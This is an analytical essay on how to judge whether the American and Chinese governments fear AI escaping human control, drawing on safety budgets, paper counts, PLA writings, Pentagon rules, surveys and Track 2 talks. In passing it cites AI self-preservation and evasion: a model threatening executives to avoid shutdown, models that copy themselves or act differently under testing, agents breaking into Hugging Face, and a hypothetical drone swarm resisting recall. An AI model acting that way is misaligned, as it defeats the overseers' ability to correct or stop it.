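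A government may spend little on AI safety whether or not it fears losing control of AI. Suppose the probability of spending less than 3% of its AI budget on safety is 0.2 for a government that has this fear and makes it a priority, 0.8 for one that has the fear but ranks other aims higher, and 0.95 for one without the fear. An analyst who initially thought the three equally likely would, after seeing a budget that small, give them probabilities of 10%, 41% and 49%. The small budget is good evidence against a government that puts the danger first. It does little to distinguish the other two, because a government worried about AI but more worried about China would also put most of the money into staying ahead.

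There are innocent reasons for a low ratio as well. American companies pay for a good deal of safety research themselves, so officials may think the work is getting done. A young field also has only so many people who can use a grant well. (An extra billion dollars next year might mostly produce a great many renamed proposals.)

Changes in the ratio could reveal more than its level. A government that sincerely feared AI but ranked the danger below other aims should still spend more on safety after an alarming incident, and should protect that spending when budgets shrink. The next American budget will be a fair test, because Kovac reports that overall federal research funding is set to fall in 2027. The House committee chose its $20 million in June, before OpenAI's swarm of agents became news in September, so funding at that level would not show that the swarm had changed anyone's mind. A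 sum close to Obernolte's $100 million in a year of cuts would be much harder to explain without some new worry, though that worry might be about hackers rather than AI escaping human control.

### How analysts count safety papers

Because the money is hard to trace, analysts often count research papers instead. They first have to decide what counts as a safety paper. A search for "AI safety" will miss a paper on models that resist shutdown if it doesn't use the phrase, and will probably return several papers on unrelated topics such as forklift safety.

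The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown's CSET, trained a machine learning model to recognise safety papers and applied it to a very large database of scholarly articles. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* notes that the researchers defined safety broadly, without limiting it to existential risk. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* adds that the model produces some false positives and covers only papers with English titles and abstracts, so research published solely in Chinese is missing.

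The latest counts, from Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety*, cover 2019 to 2024:

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Safety articles | 11,829 | 6,772 |
| Highly cited safety articles | 1,643 | 916 |
| Citations per article | 48.1 | 35.5 |
| Growth, 2019–2024 | 66% | 365% |

The United States leads China by about 1.7 to 1 in safety articles and 1.8 to 1 in highly cited ones, so weighting by citations barely changes the national comparison. It matters more for individual institutions. Carnegie Mellon University published more safety articles than Tsinghua, but Tsinghua had more highly cited ones, 145 to 126. China's output grew rapidly, but India's grew by 1,481%, and few people would take that as a sign that the Indian government is alarmed about AI.

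These figures are less reliable than they look. The previous edition, covering 2018 to 2023, found about 45,000 articles worldwide, of which 30%, or roughly 13,500, had American authors. The field is growing, so moving the window forward a year should have raised that number, but the new American total is about 1,700 lower. American research can't have shrunk that much, so the database or the classifier must have changed. The revision reduced the ratio of American to Chinese articles from 2.5 to 1.7. The American share of the most cited papers also fell, from 58% in Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* to 44% in the next edition and 30% in the latest, but this probably reflects similar revisions and not a real collapse.

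National paper counts also depend on how papers are assigned to countries. ETO assigns a paper to every country where at least one author works, so a paper with nine authors in Beijing and one in London counts once for China and once for Britain. A paper by a Chinese citizen working at Berkeley counts for the United States.

Poleg's *U.S. vs. China Share of AI Research Papers* finds that China appeared on roughly twice as many indexed AI papers as the United States in 2025. Combined with ETO's safety counts, this implies that an American AI paper is about three and a half times as likely as a Chinese one to be about safety. The multiple is very rough because the two sources cover different years and use different databases, but ETO also found Chinese authors less prominent in safety than in AI generally. Safety is a small share of AI research in both countries, and it made up only about 2%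 of AI research worldwide in the 2018–2023 data.

### Counting only work on advanced systems

Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, uses a much narrower definition than ETO's. It counts only papers and preprints that are relevant to the safety of frontier models and have substantial Chinese authorship. On that basis, China produced nearly 15 papers a month in spring 2024. If ETO's Chinese total grew at a steady rate, it would have reached about 2,100 articles in 2024, or nearly 180 a month, which is about twelve times Concordia's monthly figure.

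Chinese output has since risen quickly by the narrow measure. Concordia AI counted about 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026).

Nobody seems to have applied the same definition to American papers, so the ranking by the narrow count depends on a guess. In *Nathan Goes to China*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution about a July 2026 visit, the host estimated that the United States and the rest of the English-speaking world produce anywhere from 50 papers a month to a few hundred. If "a few hundred" means 300, the Western lead over China is between nothing and about five to one. An analyst can't use the broad count to narrow that range, because most of the papers in it are on other subjects.

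Even Concordia AI's count is too broad for judging fear of losing control of AI, because it includes work on jailbreaks, on marking AI-generated content, and on chemical and biological misuse. But some of the recent Chinese papers directly address that risk. The podcast mentions one on models that copy themselves, one on models that behave differently when they detect a test, and a set of tests for deception.

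### Who chose the research

The most important fact about a safety paper, when judging what a government believes, is who decided it should be written. A Chinese safety paper is not necessarily an act of the Chinese state, even though Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *China's Advanced AI Research*, call state involvement in Chinese AI "ubiquitous".

Concordia AI's figures leave it uncertain how much of the research the state directs. Of the 28 key research groups it identified, 20 are at universities. The Shanghai AI Lab, which the city government backs, helped to write about one paper in ten. The state-directed share is therefore about 10% if only that lab's work counts, but most of the output if work from every public university counts too. Even at a state institution such as Tsinghua, though, a professor may choose a topic because foreign colleagues are citing papers on it.

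The American figures have a similar problem because they include company research. ETO's list of the ten most productive companies includes six American firms, which account for about 1,330 safety articles, or 11% of the American total, and three Chinese firms, which account for about 5% of China's. Joint papers make both figures slightly too high. Those articles show what the companies found worth studying, so a Chinese analyst would be wrong to treat the American ones as evidence of what Washington believes.

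China also has almost no independent AI safety charities, the kind a few people can start by persuading one rich donor to fund an unpopular idea. EconoTimes quotes the writer Nick Corvino as saying that independent researchers there have "basically no money". Chinese law requires foreign nonprofits to register an office or work through a Chinese partner, and domestic charities must uphold the Party's leadership. The shortage is therefore better evidence of how Beijing treats independent organisations than of how it sees AI.

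Research that a ministry ordered is better evidence of official concern than research that scientists chose themselves, though the ministry might only want papers to show foreigners. The most persuasive evidence would be a ministry publicly asking Chinese universities for proposals on a specific problem, such as how to stop a model that has copied itself to other computers, and then adopting a rule or a piece of equipment based on the results. A ministry that only wanted to impress foreigners would have little reason to put the research to use.

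## Military writings and practice

Armed forces deserve separate attention because they would operate some of the AI systems in question, and their own troops would be nearby if one escaped control. They also write a great deal for their own officers. *The “Cans” and “Cannots” of the Military Application of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, 2024), for example, appeared in *People's Navy* as part of a series meant to teach Chinese naval personnel about AI warfare. Someone writing for sailors has little reason to reassure foreigners and good reason to be frank about weapons the sailors may have to work near. But the series was also meant to explain Xi Jinping's call for the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, to speed up its work on unmanned combat forces, so contributors also had a reason to sound enthusiastic.

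### Three worries about controllability

Military writers in both countries insist that AI must be controllable, and they can mean very different things by it. Imagine a navy that sends a swarm of armed drones against enemy warships:

| Worry | What the swarm does | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | Mistakes a fishing fleet for warships | More testing, better sensors |
| Lost command | Attacks the right ships before the admiral approves, or because a junior officer launched it without asking | Clear rules about who may authorise what |
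| Runaway AI | Ignores the recall order because returning would leave its mission unfinished, and blocks attempts to switch it off | Ways to detect and stop a system that resists |

Loss of control here means only runaway AI, a system that pursues its own goals. A malfunctioning drone swarm is an accident, however many people it kills. Xi and Biden's 2024 promise about nuclear weapons also falls outside this definition, because it was about humans losing command of the weapons.

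A *PLA Daily* article from early January 2025 recommended that commanders make the plans and AI carry them out under human oversight. According to Millennium Post's *‘AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield’* (2025), the article pointed to AI's lack of self-awareness and originality. Wanting people in charge for that reason probably doesn't reflect a fear that AI will form plans of its own.

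### A general's article about AGI

On 21 January 2025 the same newspaper published a much more relevant article, "Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI", by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng. Both worked at the National Defense University, which trains the PLA's most senior commanders. Hu had been a major general and chief designer of the PLA's first large computer wargaming system, and Xi had signed the order awarding Hu a merit citation.

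*PLA Daily* is the official newspaper of the armed forces, and its editors check that articles agree with military and Party positions. But this article was a signed theory piece on page 7, in a long-running column about AI warfare, and it contained no orders. It counts as non-authoritative on the scale analysts use for Party texts, regardless of Hu's rank. Translating *tongyong rengong zhineng* is barely a problem here, because Rong and Hu spell the phrase out once and then write "AGI" in Latin letters.

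Rong and Hu ask whether AGI will only improve existing weapons, abolish war, become the ultimate deterrent, change the nature of war or overturn the theory of it. They discuss control mainly under deterrence, beginning with a dilemma about lost command. An AGI weapon deters much less if people keep the authority to fire it, but handing over that authority lets machines decide who lives and dies. They then cite a wargaming study in which language models suddenly launched nuclear attacks even from a neutral posture, which is closer to malfunction than to lost command.

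In the next paragraph, Rong and Hu suppose that AGI may one day surpass people. They cite Geoffrey Hinton's remark that he had never seen a more intelligent thing controlled by a less intelligent one, and mention researchers who doubt that anyone could supervise a superintelligent system. They ask, "Can we truly control it?", call the question worthy of deep reflection, and move on to whether war will still be bloody.

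They later insist that AI must stay under human control, but for other reasons, namely that people might misuse it in a moment of passion and that it will never be free of bias. They do want AI "aligned" with human values. They conclude that readers should embrace AGI boldly but with caution, and that learning to cooperate with it and guarding against an adversary's surprise attack with it must come first.

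Someone senior in Chinese military education understood the argument about runaway AI roughly eighteen months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. But Rong and Hu cite only foreigners on the danger, and they may have been reporting a foreign debate that they found interesting.

*PLA Daily* also publishes many theory articles. Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, counted about 370 in 2023, so finding one on almost any subject is unsurprising. Suppose each article had a 1-in-50 chance of discussing runaway AI if the PLA's leaders feared it, and a 1-in-200 chance if they didn't. The probability of at least one such discussion in a year would be 1 − 0.98³⁷⁰, or more than 99.9%, if they feared it and 1 − 0.995³⁷⁰, or 84%, if they didn't. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.2, so finding one would raise an analyst's estimate that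 the leaders fear runaway AI from 50% to only 54%.

The number of such articles would be far more informative. On the same assumptions, the leaders' newspaper would publish about seven a year if they were frightened and about two if they weren't. Rong and Hu's article had no obvious follow-up, which is evidence against the leaders being frightened, unless the discussion moved somewhere foreigners can't read it.

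### What Chinese military authors worry about

Of the 370 articles that Takagi surveyed, 132 dealt with military AI. The uses they discussed most were helping commanders make decisions (40 articles) and unmanned weapons (27). Authors who warned about losing control meant that unmanned weapons might act against their operators' intentions, or that a crisis might move faster than political leaders could respond. Some thought that AI could not surpass human intelligence before a technological singularity, so people would dominate the battlefield for the foreseeable future. Others expected AI to upgrade itself at high speed in future wars, a forecast that would alarm a Western pessimist but that Takagi presents as part of the PLA's optimism about the technology.

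*China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a CSET study (Bresnick 2024), reviewed 130 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 and concentrated on the 59 that discussed obstacles to military AI. PLA authors wrote 20 of those, defence-industry researchers 16, and academics outside the PLA 12. Many of these writers distrusted the technology more than American accounts of China had suggested, and worried that it would hit friendly troops, kill civilians or start wars.

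Bresnick illustrates their doubts about trustworthiness with 20 examples. Eight concern explainability, which is whether people can tell why a system produced a given answer, and only two concern controllability. One of the two says that doubts about controllability call for restrictions on deploying military AI. The other says that people may be unable to fully control AI systems, which could endanger society. Only this last example is plausibly about runaway AI. Because the 20 are illustrations and not a count of articles, they don't show exactly how common that worry is. The sample ends a month after ChatGPT came out, so most of the writers must have been thinking of much less capable systems.

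*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a more recent study, found even less attention to what its reviewers call "uncontrolled AI agency". They reviewed more than 100 articles from January 2024 to July 2025 for RAND, an American research organisation. Most of the literature was about "kill chains", the steps between finding a target and destroying it. The reviewers suggest three possible reasons why the risk gets little attention: PLA researchers may not care about or appreciate it, may discuss it only in classified or internal journals, or may leave it to civilians.

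The choice of journals is another likely reason. The 16 on RAND's list include *Tactical Missile Technology*, *Communication Countermeasures* and *Control Theory and Applications*. An officer worried about runaway AI would not send an essay about it to such specialized journals, so the topic's absence there is very weak evidence that officers are unconcerned. The reviewers also searched *PLA Daily* and state television by keyword, and absence there would be stronger evidence. But the topic was not completely absent, since Rong and Hu's article falls within the period.

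The difference in journals also makes it risky to compare the two studies. Most of the authors Bresnick reviewed thought that emerging technologies could destabilise relations between great powers, while Wang and colleagues found relatively little research on escalation. This is probably because Bresnick's sample included papers on strategic stability and ethics and the journals RAND reviewed mostly publish engineers, rather than because the PLA stopped worrying after 2022.

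### What foreigners don't get to read

Open military writing comes from a wide range of sources. The RAND paper quotes professors and a major general, but also a submarine academy cadet whom state television interviewed about future warfare. It also quotes an official PLA social media account that warned the United States against "opening Pandora's box" after Google relaxed its limits on military uses of AI. The cadet was repeating what cadets learn, while the account was publicly scolding a rival. Even the journal articles are contributions to a debate, and an editor may print them because they are provocative.

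According to Bresnick, the PLA has never released official guidance on its concepts for AI warfare. If it has a procedure for shutting down an AI system that resists its operators, the procedure is presumably in a classified manual, which would be better evidence than anything in the journals.

Authors also censor themselves. Because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career, Bresnick treated a recommendation to improve something as a sign that the author thought it was deficient. The pressure may be growing, since the Center for China Analysis' *PLA Watch #1* (2025) reported new rules to curb information leaks in the month that Rong and Hu published. The open literature could exaggerate the PLA's concern, because academics may speculate freely, or understate it, because the most alarming discussions are the most likely to become secret, and outsiders cannot tell which effect is larger.

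### What the Pentagon's rules cover

A Chinese analyst has an advantage here because the main American rule on autonomous weapons is public. The Pentagon first issued *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* in 2012, and the current version dates from January 2023. It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it requires rigorous testing of weapons. These rules guard against malfunction and loss of command, and a Department of Defense announcement said the directive's purpose was to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements.

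The directive's exclusions are more revealing, since it doesn't apply to autonomous cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms or systems that aren't weapons. It therefore doesn't cover AI agents that break into computers, which are the kind that have actually escaped from tests, or large models that help write war plans. The Pentagon could follow the directive fully and still have no rule for stopping an AI that escapes human control.

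On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego quotes its aim of eliminating "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum also requires AI to be "steerable, and controllable", autonomous weapons to respect the chain of command, and contracts to stop suppliers from disabling mission-critical systems without federal approval.

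That last requirement shows that by "controllable" the administration means that an American company cannot switch off a system in the middle of a war. But if a model began to resist its operators, its developer might be the first to notice and the best able to stop it, and under such a contract the developer would have to ask permission. An administration preoccupied with runaway AI would probably have included an exception for this case.

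The memorandum's critics also argued mostly about malfunction and lost command. Gallego (2026) wrote to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth that the revision could endanger American and allied troops if it curtailed testing or weakened human judgement over the use of force. A Senate committee had just approved a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reported that the revision was due in early September, but no new version seems to be public. When one appears, a Chinese analyst should probably read the list of exclusions before the principles.

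### Purchases and deployment

Procurement documents are a useful check on the journals because somebody has to deliver what the documents describe. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) draws on more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. It found that the PLA was asking for AI in every domain of war, often on timelines of three to six months. CSET has also collected 2,857 PLA contract award notices, which are somewhat better evidence because the PLA had already chosen a supplier.

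The requests are hard to reconcile with the articles about commanders staying in charge. Probasco and colleagues report that the PLA wants decision-support systems partly to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officers. The PLA calls these weaknesses the "five incapables", and they include being unable to judge a situation or make operational decisions independently. An officer who cannot judge a situation has little basis for overruling a machine that seems able to. Another request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once, over distances of more than 200 miles. One officer supervising them all could give each aircraft an average of at most 45 seconds of attention an hour.

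The PLA's purchases suggest that it is less committed to human command than its newspaper implies. They are weaker evidence of its views on runaway AI. The study covers only unclassified documents, contains no requests for major weapons, and concentrates on command, intelligence and targeting, so it would not capture a secret project to contain dangerous models.

Deployment of military AI lags well behind both writing about it and procurement. Wang and colleagues found reports of units in several regions using AI to manage supplies, but only conceptual discussion of AI systems fighting together. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports that China's military parade in September 2025 featured underwater drones and autonomous aircraft designed to fly alongside piloted jets. However, a parade is a public display and can't show how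 much an aircraft decides for itself.

Takshashila Institution's *What’s so Intelligent About China’s Warfare?* (2026) describes a gap between what the PLA has demonstrated and what it expects of AI. China has not fought a war for more than four decades, and its own experts complain that they lack combat data to train on. The gap is not evidence of caution, because an army that can't build an autonomous swarm isn't showing restraint by not fielding one.

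The United States is quickly reorganizing its military drone operations. Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 to bring them together (Vincent 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Each service will set up its own component (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). By early December, the project's leaders had set near-term deadlines in an internal memo (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). This speed is weak evidence either way about whether American officials fear runaway AI. Most military drones are far too simple to copy themselves or plot against their operators, so a general could fear the next frontier model and still order thousands of drones.

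How armed forces use frontier models is more relevant. NSPM-11, as summarized by Small Wars Journal, calls for making those models broadly available to national security staff without delay. A government that feared runaway AI might still give such an order to keep up with China. If the probability of the order is 0.4 for a government with that fear and 0.8 for one without it, the likelihood ratio is 0.5, and a Chinese analyst's estimate that Washington has the fear falls from 50% to 33%.

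The PLA has also asked for large models, including a system that would combine several of them to process news and government sources. Those requests are weaker evidence for the same conclusion, because a six-month prototype is easier to switch off than a tool that a whole headquarters depends on.

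## Interviews, surveys and unofficial dialogues

Interviewers can ask officials whether they put the chance of losing control of AI at 1% or 15%, which procurement notices and journal articles don't show. They can also ask for reasons, which affect how long the belief will last. An official alarmed by one incident may stop worrying if the next models cause no similar incidents, while one who accepts a general argument about runaway AI probably won't. Interviewing several people in one ministry may also show that they disagree, which Chinese officials usually keep out of published documents.

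Interviews and dialogues can overstate how many advisers fear losing control of AI, even when everyone is honest, because those who fear it may be more willing to talk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 of 100 senior Chinese advisers have this fear. Half of those 30 accept invitations to discuss AI safety with foreigners, and a tenth of the other 70 do. A visiting American then meets 15 advisers who fear losing control and 7 who don't, so 68% of the advisers at the meeting have the fear, more than twice the true share. The advisers who attend are also more likely to speak English and to have foreign co-authors, so they may have picked up their worries abroad.

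People may also hide views that could hurt their careers, and it is hard to know which views on AI those are. The New York Times' *Where Are China's A.I. Doomers?* suggested that officials might be silencing pessimists because they were promoting AI as an economic engine. An official who feared AI then had reason to sound calm. In July 2026, Xi warned publicly about loss of control, which DigiChina says was his first known mention of that risk for AI specifically. Officials who voice the worry now are agreeing with him, so a Chinese adviser's alarm in 2024 is better evidence of real fear than the same words in late 2026.

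### What the surveys asked

Nobody seems to have published a survey asking serving Chinese or American officials whether AI might escape human control. Such a survey is conceivable. According to the Carnegie Endowment, researchers on a 2012 security project questioned elites in government, the armed forces, business, universities and the media in both countries, and a Peking University centre ran the Chinese half. China Leadership Monitor notes that research has become more restricted under Xi, though scholars still run political surveys in China.

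The closest thing to a survey of Chinese elites on AI risk is *Survey: How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI?* (Corvino and Li, 2024), which questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University in April 2024 through online forums open only to current students. It compared their answers with American polls of the general public. A Harvard survey, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites alongside a national poll, is a better American match. The largest survey of AI researchers is by the organisation AI Impacts, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) summarises its result.

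| Who answered | What the question was about | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University, 2024 | Worry that AI could eventually threaten the human race | 17% worried, 64% not |
| 1,000 American adults, 2023 | Likelihood that AI will cause human extinction | 44% very or somewhat likely |
| 273 Harvard undergraduates, 2024 | Whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | About 40% agreed |
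| 1,001 American voters, 2023 | The same | 70% agreed |
| Thousands of AI researchers from several countries, 2023 | Probability of a catastrophic outcome | About 40% put it above 10% |

The Chinese students look far calmer than Americans, at 17% against 44%, but part of that gap may come from comparing elite students with everybody else. Harvard undergraduates were only 0.57 times as likely as American voters to call the risk a global priority. If the same factor applied to the 44%, the American figure would drop to 25%, and a gap of 27 points would shrink to 8. (This is very rough, because the questions differ.)

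The students' answers also depended on which risks they were asked to compare. They ranked misaligned AI last among possible causes of human extinction, behind nuclear war, natural disasters, climate change and pandemics. But when they ranked only the risks of AI, existential risk got the second most first-place votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy.

Corvino and Li did not report a response rate, which can matter more than the number of answers. Suppose a fifth of the officials invited to take a survey reply, and 60% of those who reply are afraid. The true share of invited officials who are afraid could then be anywhere from 12%, if none of those who didn't reply are afraid, to 92%, if all of them are.

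Evidence about working Chinese researchers is thinner still. A centre run by Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, surveyed students and scholars in AI fields. Corvino and Li report that 76% of them thought "strong AI" was achievable, but this doesn't show that they feared it. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewees who knew Chinese laboratories reported widespread scepticism about an intelligence explosion. One said that Chinese companies just wanted to use AI to make some money. These accounts are second-hand, and the study calls its international comparisons speculative.

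Ignorance of the arguments may explain some of the scepticism. *Why do Experts Disagree* found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. If reading about the subject makes researchers worry, concern in China should grow as more researchers there read about it. But researchers may instead read about it because they are already worried.

### Advisers with public views

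Foreigners who argue that China fears runaway AI usually cite Andrew Yao, Xue Lan or Zeng Yi. MIRI's memo describes all three as concerned that superhuman AI could be deadly, but their statements vary in strength.

Zeng has been the most explicit. In 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction, and he signed an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. On a panel with Senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, he said that nobody had a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe. Yao warned of "existential risks" in June 2025 and cited a model that sent threatening emails to company executives to avoid shutdown. Xue complained on the Sanders panel that international agreements on AI were fragmented, which is a worry about governance. The strongest evidence that Xue fears catastrophe comes from joint statements, which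 other people helped write.

Yao and Zeng are probably sincere. Zeng said these things three years before Xi made them safe to say, and the Carnegie Endowment judged that the experts behind China's AI safety association "appear genuinely concerned about catastrophic AI risk". Logogram suggests that some Chinese scientists may talk about safety to join a global class of farsighted visionaries, but probably not to fool foreigners, since many of the remarks it collected come from speeches in Chinese to Chinese audiences.

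The work of these scientists' own institutions is a useful check on what they say. Zhou Bowen says that safety should advance as fast as capability, and the Shanghai AI Lab, which he directs, does much of China's best work on testing models for dangerous abilities. Huang Tiejun signed the 2023 pause letter and has called for investing as much in responding to risks as in development, but the Beijing Academy of AI, which he chairs, has produced little safety research. Huang later said that one should build stronger shields instead of blunting the spear.

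Other prominent Chinese experts doubt the technology or worry about its economic effects. Fu (2025), in *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, collects many examples:

- Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, thinks that people exaggerate isolated successes.
- Zhu Songchun, who directs a state-backed programme to build AGI, calls the field chaotic in substance.
- Cai Fang, a labour economist, says that technological progress has no trickle-down effect on employment.
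- Tan Tieniu, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warns that provinces copying one another's AI projects will end up with overcapacity and bad debts.

Fu also quotes a serving official, CAC chief engineer Sun Weimin, who said in April 2025 that large models were overhyped and still far from being real production tools. Someone with that view is unlikely to fear that these models will escape human control. Models have improved enormously since then, so Sun may think differently now.

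Xi spoke publicly about waste, a concern of the economists, a year before he mentioned losing control of AI. In July 2025 he asked a conference on cities whether every province really ought to be going into AI, computing power and electric cars. Tan had made nearly the same point at that year's parliamentary meetings, though Xi may not have got it from Tan.

### What people say at Track 2 talks

The best-known Track 2 series on AI is between Tsinghua and Brookings. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), two American participants, R. David Edelman and Ryan Hass, discuss what it has achieved in seven years. Edelman says that the talks let experts explore ideas while governments keep "total deniability". That makes it easier to try out a compromise, but it also makes the talks weaker evidence of what a government believes, because a government loses little by letting its scholars sound frightened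 if it can disown everything they say.

Accounts of the talks differ in emphasis. Xiao Qian, a Tsinghua participant, writes in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026) that Track 2 discussions have covered loss of control and that many experts on both sides share similar concerns. When Edelman and Hass listed what worried both countries, they talked about hackers and about terrorists with biological weapons. So loss of control may not have been what alarmed people most.

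"Existential risk" can mean different things at these meetings. Geopolitechs reports that American experts wanted to know whether China took existential risks seriously, then explains the term as AI's use in controlling and making nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. A Chinese expert who used the term that way could sincerely agree with an American about existential risk without having any view on whether AI might escape human control.

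A separate series of dialogues on military AI shows how hard it is to interpret a single remark. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), an American participant said that a Chinese official had once proposed a "75% safety level". When the Americans objected to a 25% risk of an accident, the official asked whether that meant one dead American. The participant thought this might have been a joke. The participant also assumed that somebody at every meeting was there to collect information on the Americans, and didn't mind, because an intelligence report would get their arguments to Beijing faster. If Chinese participants also assume that someone is collecting information on them, what they say in confidence is partly a message to Washington.

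Chinese participants have a similar problem when they use these talks to judge the United States. Hass and Edelman both served in Barack Obama's White House, so their anxiety about AI is poor evidence of what Trump's officials think.

### The International Dialogues on AI Safety

The series that Yao and Zhang Yaqin helped to found, the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), focuses much more closely on loss of control. Two Western scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, convened the first meeting with them. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists four meetings and their statements:

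| Meeting | What the signatories asked for |
|---|---|
| Ditchley Park, near Oxford, October 2023 | Coordinated research and governance to prevent uncontrolled frontier AI development |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself, seeks power, deceives its makers, or helps people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks |
| Venice, September 2024 | Agreements for AI emergencies, safety guarantees from developers, and money for research on verification |
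| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety tests before and after release, red lines that outsiders can verify, and safer designs |

Yao signed all four statements. Xue and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, signed the last three, and Zeng signed the first three. People from AI companies have signed too, including the head of Zhipu, who signed the Beijing statement, and an Anthropic researcher, who signed the Venice and Shanghai statements.

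The circle of Chinese participants is small. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists Yao, Xue, Zhang Yaqin and Zhou, all in their individual capacities, on the steering committee of another safety exchange, held in May 2026. All four had attended the Shanghai dialogue, so an analyst who treated Shanghai and Singapore as independent samples of Chinese opinion would count them twice.

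According to IDAIS, the scientists met senior Chinese officials after the Beijing and Shanghai meetings, and the officials in Beijing "expressed enthusiasm" about the red lines. IDAIS doesn't name the officials, and hosts are usually polite to a visiting Turing Award winner, so their enthusiasm is weak evidence of what they believe.

Later official texts are a better test of whether the scientists' conclusions reached anyone in power. In Shanghai, the scientists wrote that some AI systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their makers' control. Qing Yuan made much the same claim in *Qiushi* sixteen months later, but the Hugging Face break-in happened in between, so the idea could have come from the news. Qing Yuan also left the red lines undefined. If the idea did come from the scientists, it came without the definitions they had spelled out in Beijing, which are the part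 that would restrict anybody.

CAICT provides a stronger link. Wei Kai, who directs its AI institute, and Hu Naying signed the Shanghai statement, and seven months later CAICT added deception and loss of control to its safety benchmark. They may have signed because CAICT was already planning the tests. Either way, the concern had reached a body that could act on it, though one far below the Politburo.

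Track 2 participants may also have influenced what leaders discuss. The American who spoke to DefenseScoop thought the Biden-Xi summit of November 2023 probably wouldn't have produced results on AI without such talks. But participants tend to rate their own work highly, and ChatGPT's success could have put AI on the agenda anyway. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Xiao called for better communication about major AI incidents. By September the two governments were exploring an alert system for them, as Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. However, governments have set up hotlines for decades, so they may have had the idea without Xiao.

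### How to ask an official a risky question

Researchers who study Chinese public opinion have developed ways to let people answer honestly without revealing their individual views. In a list experiment, half the respondents see four harmless statements and say how many they agree with, but not which. The other half do the same with a sensitive statement added to the list. If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.4, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement, but nobody can tell which ones.

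Survey results can depend heavily on how the question is asked. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?*, by Carter, Carter and Schick, found that more than 90% of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but between 50% and 70% did in list experiments, which conceal individual answers. Other studies disagree about how much people hide. *Support for government in China*, by Hickel, cites one that found a drop of only 4 points in trust in the national government and others that put support at between 62% and 77%. People presumably hide less about AI than about the Party, but the students in Corvino and Li's study had to give their WeChat IDs to be paid, which probably made them less candid.

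List experiments suit the public much better than officials because they need so many respondents. If answers typically vary by about one statement from person to person, a survey of 200 officials, with 100 in each group, has a margin of error of 1.96 × √(1/100 + 1/100) = 0.28, or 28 percentage points. If the estimate were 30%, the true share could be anywhere from 2% to 58%. Cutting the margin to 10 points would take more than 1,500 officials.

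A coin toss works better for small groups. Each official secretly tosses a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If 65% say yes, about 50 points come from officials who tossed heads. The other 15 come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 30% of that half fear AI could escape human control. With 200 officials, the margin of error is 13 points. A nervous official may still say "no" however the coin lands.

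*In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) uses a simpler check, comparing how often people answer "don't know" to sensitive political questions and to harmless ones. If officials readily gave a probability for a chip shortage but not for AI escaping human control, an analyst would have reason to suspect that they were hiding something or had never thought about the risk.

A good elite survey would draw names at random from a complete list of the people whose views matter. Keller, Elkink and Tung took this approach with specialists on Chinese politics in *China Elites Expert Survey*. The survey would define loss of control in both languages, because the Chinese term *shikong* is broad, and ask for a probability by a stated date. It would also ask what officials would give up to reduce the danger, since a frightened official may still put the AI race first. Its organisers would publish the response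 rate and repeat the survey after the next serious incident.

An American version would be much easier to run. The Chicago Council's *Divisions on US-China Policy* describes a 2020 survey of more than 900 opinion leaders, including executive branch officials and congressional staff, on China policy. If someone surveyed similar people about AI and published the answers, Beijing could read them for free.

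## Intelligence reporting and its Cold War record

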